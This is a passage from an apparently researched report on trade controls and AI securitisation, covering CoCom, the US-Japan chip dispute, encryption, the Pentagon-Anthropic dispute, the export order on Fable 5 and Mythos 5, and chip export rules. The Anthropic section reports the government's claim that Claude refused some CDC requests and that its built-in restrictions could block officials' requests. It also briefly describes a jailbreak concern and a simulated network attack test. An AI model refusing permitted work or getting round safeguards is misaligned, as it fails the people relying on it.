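CoCom did little visible harm to the trading system. In the 45 years before it ended in 1994, GATT members repeatedly cut tariffs and agreed to found the WTO. A large export ban can therefore coexist with a liberal trade order. But the Soviet Union never joined the GATT, so banning sales to it broke no GATT commitment. Czechoslovakia, which did belong, complained about American export licensing in 1949 and lost. China, by contrast, has been a WTO member since 2001 and is one of the world's biggest traders, so restrictions on it discriminate against a major member.

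In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body, replaced CoCom. It now has 42 participating countries, including Russia. They keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom.

### The chip dispute between the United States and Japan

The closest precedent for current disputes over AI chips, the conflict between the United States and Japan over semiconductors, began with complaints from companies. According to the Cato Institute, American firms' share of chips sold on the open market fell from 60 per cent in 1975 to less than 50 per cent in 1985, while the Japanese share doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Much of the conflict concerned memory chips, which made up only 18 per cent of American chip purchases. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, explains that competition in memory chips was so fierce because one company's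 chip is almost identical to another's, a new generation arrives every few years, and an extra chip costs little to make once the factory exists. When demand is weak, each firm is tempted to undercut the others.

American chip makers told Washington that Japan was keeping them out of its market and dumping chips abroad, or selling them at unfairly low prices. Industry groups described the sector as "strategic" because of its links to computers and defence. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a complaint about access to the Japanese market, and individual companies followed with complaints about dumping. That December the Department of Commerce took the unusual step of opening a dumping case that no company had requested.

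In an agreement the two governments signed in September 1986, Japan agreed to prevent dumping in the United States and to monitor the prices its firms charged in other countries. It also promised to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan, with a target of 20 per cent of the market within five years. In return, the United States suspended its trade cases. Six months later President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and announced tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. Irwin calls this the first and largest such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. The dispute was formally about fair trade, but few industries of this size had received so much attention from a president.

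In the late 1980s, Japan's trade ministry discouraged cheap chip sales to allies such as West Germany by using export controls designed to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the GATT panel report *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the ministry already issued export licences for chips to enforce CoCom's rules, and from November 1986 it also used them to monitor prices. Two months later it cut the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen, which almost doubled the number of applications. Some applications took several months. The ministry could not refuse a licence because of a low price, but it contacted firms whose prices looked "extremely below costs". It also published demand forecasts and expected manufacturers to keep their output roughly in line with them.

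The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, complained to the GATT after a deal between the United States and Japan raised chip prices for its computer makers. Japan replied that its requests to companies had no legal force. The GATT panel considered the requests, reporting duties and forecasts together and found that they restricted exports, which Article XI forbids. Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, said the key finding concerned the Japanese measures "in their totality" (Los Angeles Times, *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). The panel did not find that Japan was favouring American chips over European ones in its own market. The ruling mattered beyond chips because governments at the time often arranged "voluntary" limits on exports to avoid the GATT's formal procedures.

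Japan could have blocked the report under the rules of the time. It disagreed with parts of the report but let it pass in May 1988 and promised to comply, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1988). *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan's ambassador announced that the ministry would collect price information only after chips had left the country. The EEC had waited about two and a half years, but the rules had changed the behaviour of a leading economic power in an industry that its partner considered strategic. Neither Japan nor the United States relied on the security exception, so the case does not show whether a panel could have restrained a measure that a government defended on security grounds.

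*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) argues that the agreement's price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor guaranteed unusually high profits to makers of memory chips, about 90 per cent of which were Japanese. It also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could still buy chips cheaply. The agreement therefore moved profits to foreign firms, whereas strategic-trade policy aims to move them to domestic ones.

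According to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, American computer makers paid 30 to 40 per cent more for chips in the late 1980s than before the agreement. The foundation was campaigning against the agreement, and part of the rise came from a recovery in demand for computers, but the buyers blamed the agreement. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group to oppose it, and in 1991 they got the rules on dumping removed. The target for foreign firms' share of the Japanese market survived because it cost American buyers nothing, and that share reached 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992.

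The US government also paid for research. In 1987 fourteen American companies formed a consortium called Sematech to improve chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons, contributed about $100 million a year. The sum was small for an industry that Irwin says shipped $25.7 billion of products in 1989, and the companies stayed in charge. American firms regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. It is unclear how much Sematech helped, because Intel was thriving in microprocessors, which Sematech did not design, and South Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japan. The consortium gave up federal money in 1996 and later admitted foreign members.

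The chip agreement expired in July 1996, ten years after Washington and Tokyo had set out to raise the price of chips. That December, 29 governments signed the Information Technology Agreement at a WTO meeting in Singapore. They promised to abolish tariffs on computers, chips, telecommunications equipment and the machines that make chips, mostly by 2000. As most-favoured-nation treatment requires, they extended the zero tariffs to all WTO members, including those that had not signed. But the new agreement covered only tariffs, so governments remained as free as before to use export controls and subsidies.

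Openness returned partly because the restrictions hurt powerful American companies that could complain to Congress. The buyers who lose most from today's chip controls are in China and have no such influence in Washington. American chip makers lose sales and can lobby, but politicians can more easily side with IBM against a price rise than with a chip maker that wants to supply a rival's data centres. Japan was also an ally, and by 1996 few Americans still feared its chip industry. The episode is therefore better evidence of how commercial disputes end than of how military rivalries end.

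### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly the business of intelligence agencies. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, which later made secure online shopping possible. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to regain control. One of its employees warned the organisers of a 1977 conference that publishing such research might break the law, but the conference went ahead. The following year the agency issued secrecy orders on two inventions by outside researchers, then withdrew both orders after public protests.

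Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only weaker versions abroad. Many did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one to everybody, which left Americans less secure too. In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which had strong encryption and easier export rules but would give the government access to the keys. All but two of the 320 public comments were negative. The Justice Department bought 9,000 devices to start the market, but all other buyers combined bought fewer than 8,000.

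Several pressures led Washington to loosen its export controls on encryption. A 1990s survey counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it, so foreign customers could buy from other countries. American firms complained of losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and members of Congress introduced bills on their behalf. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program that spread over the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a researcher who wanted to publish his own code, persuaded two courts that the controls violated his freedom of speech. The administration eased the rules in 1998 and relaxed them much further in January 2000. Nobody can say which pressure was decisive, because they all built up in the same decade.

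The NSA continued to seek access to data after trade reopened. In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that some companies had been giving it broad access. Reuters reported that the agency had also agreed to pay the security firm RSA $10 million to make a weak component the default in RSA's products. The end of a trade restriction may therefore mean only that a government has found another way to achieve its aims.

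The history of encryption controls is a better guide to controlling published AI models than to controlling chips. Anyone can copy published model weights, just as anyone could copy Zimmermann's program at no cost. Copying an advanced chip requires a factory that few companies know how to build, so controls on chips should remain effective for longer.

Leung uses encryption, aerospace and biotechnology to test a general model of how states, firms and researchers compete for control of a technology. In the first phase, the state pays for research whose commercial value is uncertain. In the second, firms see a chance to profit and take over most of the funding and innovation. In the third, a few firms dominate, the public begins to worry, and the state tries harder to stop the technology from reaching adversaries. Firms and the state need each other throughout, because the armed forces want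 the firms' products and the firms want military contracts.

This pattern supports Dafoe's first claim better than his second claim, that states take the lead. In Leung's cases, money and expertise moved from governments to companies, and governments increasingly wanted to restrict those companies. A government that comes to see AI as strategic may therefore be more likely to regulate its companies and limit their exports than to replace them.

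### How much these cases can say about AI

Leung chose her cases from seven technologies, which she rated for economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use. She rated nuclear technology low on breadth and microprocessors low on security. That was three years before the American chip controls, and a historian would probably rate microprocessors higher on security today, which would change the list of precedents.

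She also refined the model while studying the cases, so the match between them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In her thesis, she did correctly predict that governments would use export controls to limit the spread of AI, as the United States began to do in 2022. But this was not a very risky prediction, because the Department of Commerce had asked for comments on such controls in November 2018.

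The best-remembered cases are mostly those in which alarm led to restrictions. In 1981 Japan announced a project to build "fifth-generation" computers with artificial intelligence, and alarmed American officials responded with a military AI programme that spent about $1 billion over the next decade. Neither project achieved its main aims, and world trade went on as before. A fair test of Dafoe's hypothesis would include such episodes, and they would probably make alarm seem less likely to lead to restrictions than it does from the famous cases alone.

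AI's private funding and many civilian uses could lead to either looser or tighter restrictions. More companies stand to lose from restrictions on AI than from those on nuclear weapons, and commercial opposition ended the price floors on chips and most of the controls on encryption. But officials have more reasons to intervene in a technology that matters to the whole economy, and CoCom's lists kept growing because so many civilian goods had some military use.

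The chip restrictions lasted ten years and the encryption controls about twenty-five. CoCom, the only one of the three that targeted a military rival, lasted until the rival had collapsed. But when relations thawed in the 1970s, its members relaxed the controls by granting thousands of exceptions a year. Controls on China might also loosen if relations improve, long before anyone repeals them.

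## How far governments now control and pay for AI development

Control and funding can grow separately, as two American deals in 2025 illustrate. In June the US government approved the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company and received, without paying, a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. In August it agreed to take a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, but promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Dafoe's second claim, that states take the lead from companies, is about control, while his third, that states pay for a race, is about funding.

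### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

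On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

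According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon invoked two laws: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier it considers risky. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The official who wrote the government's four-page rationale was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation became final, he emailed the company to say that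 the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. In April it refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. International Business Times' *Pentagon Can Keep Anthropic Out Of Its AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the majority's reasons included the Pentagon's evidence that restrictions built into Claude could stop it from carrying out officials' requests, and the two sides' disagreement over whether the contract limits applied during an overseas operation. In the California case, the government had cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency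 thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed them.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define risk differently. In *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 explains that the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems. Under the 2018 act, as the appeals court read it, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

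For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot order its contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already backed away from that wider ban in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and that the section 3252 designation alone would not stop contractors from using it to write software for national security systems.

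The wider ban would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the full measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, including at least half of its sales to defence contractors and similar clients. The government's leverage therefore came mainly from its power over Anthropic's other customers.

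The Pentagon's attempt to direct Anthropic failed, since it never got the contract terms it wanted, but the attempt may have more effect on other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. If a company quietly drops its own restrictions to avoid such a dispute, the state gains more control, but outsiders may never hear of it.

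### The order to withdraw two models

The Commerce Department intervened more forcefully in June, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a limited group of users. In a letter on 12 June, the department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

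Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction on Anthropic's models the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A letter from a member of Congress identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The rules that implement the Act let officials require a licence for a named product by sending one company an "is informed" letter, without issuing a general regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the "is informed" letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

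The order could apply to people inside the United States because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this rule may not fit AI models. A deemed export requires someone to release the technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. The letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access alone does not count as release.

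Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but an independent test partly supports its argument. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites a British government trial in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often, which makes it more dangerous, so GPT-5.5's result does not prove that the order was pointless.

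The government first let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to DW.

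In 2018 Dafoe asked which legal tools governments would use to control AI companies. In these two cases officials used purchasing rules and export rules, which Congress had not written for this purpose. The export rules proved stronger. With one letter, officials took a product away from customers around the world, and within three weeks they had obtained commitments from its maker, Anthropic. They vetoed a release but did not tell Anthropic what to research or which models to train. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, though through a transparent process set out in law.

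The chip controls are aimed mainly at China, but the June order cut off customers in Britain and Japan. An allied government that had built Fable 5 into its services would have lost it overnight.

### Shares in chip and AI companies

The Intel deal shows how a government can become a large shareholder without spending more. In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would buy shares in the company for $8.9 billion, using money it would otherwise have given Intel without receiving shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from an award for making secure chips for the armed forces.

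The government took no seat on Intel's board, but it got the right to buy another 5 per cent of the company at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. That right discourages Intel from selling the part of the business that officials consider strategic, but it does not let the government decide what the factories make.

In 2026 officials and AI companies reportedly discussed federal stakes in companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI's idea of a 5 per cent stake. Reports of talks are much weaker evidence of state control than a completed purchase. A stake of that size would also give the government few votes, unless it came with special rights like those in the US Steel deal.

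Such a stake could still be a valuable way to share wealth. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November. Five per cent of that would be about $88 billion, or some $250 for each American. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and a national fund holding AI shares could work similarly. A government might want this even if it had no rivals abroad, for instance because it expected AI to replace many workers.

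Public ownership alone is poor evidence that a government has securitised AI, because a government may take a stake in a company to share wealth rather than to gain control. The terms of the stake help to show its purpose. A government needs dividends or the right to sell its shares if it wants to share wealth, and votes, a board seat or a veto if it wants control.

### How China directs its companies

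China has more regular ways of directing its companies. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, describes China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion", under which the state expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces and reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. The state supports promising companies by buying their early products. In 2017 the science ministry also chose companies to lead particular fields of AI, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging.

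A small stake can give the Chinese government more power over a company than the Intel deal gave Washington. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. China also requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A Chinese company that disliked an official demand could not expect to win in court as Anthropic did in California, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

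Even so, companies lead much of AI development. Bego notes that China's large technology firms now depend less on the government as a customer, and DeepSeek is a private company. She reports that the Chinese armed forces are using DeepSeek's models in experiments with drones. This is weak evidence of who directs DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models, and the American armed forces use commercial models too.

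### Public and private money

Most figures for public spending on AI are amounts promised. The totals governments announce may cover several years, include private money, or count spending on chips for cars and phones. The table therefore gives the status of each sum. The figure for data-centre spending comes from Bego, the figure for Anthropic's share sale from the Associated Press, and the figure for bonds from Reuters (2026), *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

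| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Public or partly public** | | |
| US chip programme, 2022 | $52.7 billion over five years | Approved by Congress |
| US military autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested from Congress |
| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Committed by shareholders |
| China's AI industry fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Committed by shareholders |
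| EU InvestAI plan, 2025 | €200 billion | Announced target, mostly private money |
| Emirati investment in a French AI campus, 2025 | €30–50 billion | Announced |
| **Private** | | |
| Large US cloud companies' infrastructure, 2025 | More than $300 billion | Spent |
| Large cloud companies' bonds, 2026 | More than $300 billion | On track for the year, as of November |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | About $81 billion | Sold |

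The private sums overlap, because cloud companies borrow to build data centres and Anthropic pays some of the same companies for computing power. But data-centre spending alone is far larger than the public programmes. The American chip programme averages about $10.5 billion a year, and the cloud companies spent at least 28 times that in 2025. Investors also paid more for Anthropic's shares in one sale than Congress gave the whole chip industry for five years.

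This comparison understates American public support, because chip makers can also claim a tax credit on new factories. The credit began at 25 per cent of the investment, later rose to 35 per cent, and has no overall limit. On the other hand, actual spending often falls short of what was promised. For the 2024 fiscal year, the 2022 act authorised $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds research in many fields including AI, but Congress then gave it about $9.1 billion.

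Private companies also fund AI development in China. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than the capital of the state's third chip fund. Chinese state funds are still important for chip factories, which may lose money for years before they can compete. These national totals exclude support from local governments and state banks.

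Investment by Gulf governments complicates the distinction between public and private money. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in the American developers OpenAI and xAI. This state money helps private companies in another country. The purchases seem aimed more at profit and influence than at building a national rival.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, which is about as much per year as the chip programme. However, the contracts covered much besides AI, and a contract's stated value is often a maximum, as it was for Anthropic's $200 million agreement.

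Public money has gone mainly to the parts of AI development that private investors find least attractive, such as chip factories in countries where they are expensive to build and equipment that only armies buy. Developers have needed little of it to train the leading models, so the claim that states are paying for an AI race is best supported for chips and least supported for models.

### Defence money outside the two leaders

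Other countries cannot match American spending on data centres, but Bego thinks defence budgets could help them catch up in parts of the industry. Her paper deals largely with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. By one estimate, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. In the European Union, venture-backed investment in dual-use AI grew by about 80 per cent in a year. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier.

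Bego argues that military orders can give a young company revenue before it has civilian buyers, and attract investors and engineers to the area. Some of them later start other businesses or adapt military products for civilian use. Silicon Valley grew this way on Cold War contracts. South Korea's government has drawn big manufacturers and the technology sector into military production, and the country now exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Many of Israel's technology workers served in its armed forces, and the country ranks seventh in the world in one AI index, although its economy is the 29th largest.

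Fear of dependence on foreign technology is another motive. Japan subsidises domestic cloud computing and prioritises dual-use technology in government research spending. Many European founders of defence start-ups say they want the continent to rely less on technology from abroad.

The sums are small compared with the cost of leading models. One of Europe's newest defence-technology funds is worth €500 million, while American cloud companies spend several hundred times that in a year. Defence-technology investment in the United States is about three times that of Europe's NATO members combined. Much of the European growth started from a low base, and few deals are large. Most of a defence budget pays for soldiers and conventional weapons, so a doubled budget does not mean that spending on AI has doubled. Bego calls her projections speculative.

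She distinguishes the race to build the most advanced models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find new uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two. Ukraine, for example, has developed drone software on the battlefield that reportedly outperforms Western products. Ding and Dafoe similarly argue that national strength depends on how widely a country uses AI. If they are right, a government could compete without paying for the largest models.

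These programmes may affect trade even if they produce no leading model. Governments that finance domestic suppliers for security reasons are likely to buy from them too. Bego expects more "buy local" rules and incompatible national systems, which would force software companies to build separate versions for different countries.

### Who is leading whom

The American evidence fits Leung's account of earlier technologies better than Dafoe's claim that states take over. Companies still decide what to research, pay for most of it and own the results. The government mainly intervenes when companies want to release a model abroad or sell it to the armed forces. The evidence of a takeover would be stronger if officials chose what a company trains, or if a state laboratory hired away the company's researchers and bought most of its computing power. The Defense Production Act might have allowed something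 closer to a takeover, but Hegseth only threatened to use it.

Some of the apparent growth in state power may be growth in the companies' influence. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and the company limited its involvement. By 2026 several large technology companies were openly taking part, and the Pentagon was offering commercial models to its three million staff. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the armed forces, said that year that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the nation. Bego calls this trend "patriotic tech". Companies that present themselves as national assets can ask for contracts and lighter regulation, and may also ask the government to rescue them if their investments fail.

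That reading explains the contracts well, but not the treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic had also sought military work and obtained a top-secret security clearance, yet it refused terms that would have kept the Pentagon's business. The June order then took its newest products off the market. One way to test the two readings is to look at what happens to AI companies as a group when officials invoke security. If the companies gain money or freedom, they are probably using the language of security to their advantage. If they lose sales they wanted to make, the state is exercising control. One company's results are not enough, because an order that hurts Anthropic may bring customers to OpenAI.

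Security language can also hide a political quarrel. Judge Lin concluded that the Pentagon had invoked security to punish a critic, and she noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. If she is right, the designation is evidence of how much power security law gives officials, but it is not evidence that they saw Anthropic as a threat. A count of security measures against AI companies would overstate securitisation if it included every case like this.

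Foreign customers may not care which reading is correct. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, its chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services. In 2026, the June order cut off foreign users of two leading AI models. A foreign government that fears its hospitals or tax offices could lose service in the same way has a reason to pay more for a domestic supplier, even if the US government never buys a share in an AI company or funds a model.

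## Export controls on AI and their measured effects

American export controls are meant to reduce China's computing power. They also reduce American companies' sales and may lead foreign governments to look for suppliers outside the United States. Researchers have tried to measure the lost sales and the effect on China's computing power, and their estimates depend on what they think would have happened without the controls.

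### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip that began shipping in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the thresholds of October 2023, exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers, has a TPP of about 2,400.

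Thresholds encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. The first thresholds, in October 2022, also took account of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia offered China the H800, which had slower connections than the H100. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models. BIS changed the thresholds a year later. It also began requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the chips were going, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

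A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to a formality, depending on how officials review applications. They normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each sale on its merits under case-by-case review.

BIS also keeps lists of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a risk. An American firm needs a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the most important of these, the Entity List. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, BIS added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, but 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the recent additions had helped Russia evade controls and were unrelated to AI.

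The foreign direct product rule, which Washington revived against Huawei, also covers other foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS used it to claim authority over ASML's lithography machines until the Netherlands introduced similar controls.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a weakness in export controls on AI chips. The controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer sends it on through a third country, and stop barred companies from renting the same computing power over the internet, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

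### From October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | American measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds; licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, with wider reach over foreign-made goods | Tighter |
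| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | Tighter, but BIS gave up enforcing it in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | End of the ban on H20 sales | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extension of the lists to subsidiaries of listed companies | Tighter, but suspended in November for a year |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
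| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces the spread of export controls from chips to model weights and then, with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, to finished models.

The largest loosening came in January 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out its terms. BIS would consider sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. That covers Nvidia's H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain above the limit. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and may not delay American orders. An American laboratory must test samples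 before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Sales did not recover at once. Chinese companies had to wait several months for permission to order the H200, and the permission covered only particular institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home. The interim rule of November 2026 addresses this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more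 than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. All five are trading partners, and none is under an American arms embargo. A control aimed at China therefore also applies to countries that Washington does not describe as adversaries.

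### China's controls

China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 that, according to CSIS, borrowed heavily from the American system. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export raw materials such as gallium and germanium, which chip makers use, and it added several rare earths in April 2025. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan. Shipments of the controlled products to Japan appear to have fallen by 43 per cent in the first two months, and shipments of rare earths by 78 per cent, according to public data. Two months are too few to show whether Japanese buyers will find other suppliers, as they partly did after China's restrictions in 2010.

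China's AI measures of October 2026, which include Announcement No. 48, combine a registration duty already in force with draft export limits that are much more ambitious. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

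China's commerce ministry said the limits would protect security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The last reason concerns a danger to people everywhere, although the measure would keep Chinese technology in China. Its effect will depend on whether officials count publishing a model online as an export. If they do, foreign companies that build on China's largest free models could lose access to new versions.

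### When controls become bargaining chips

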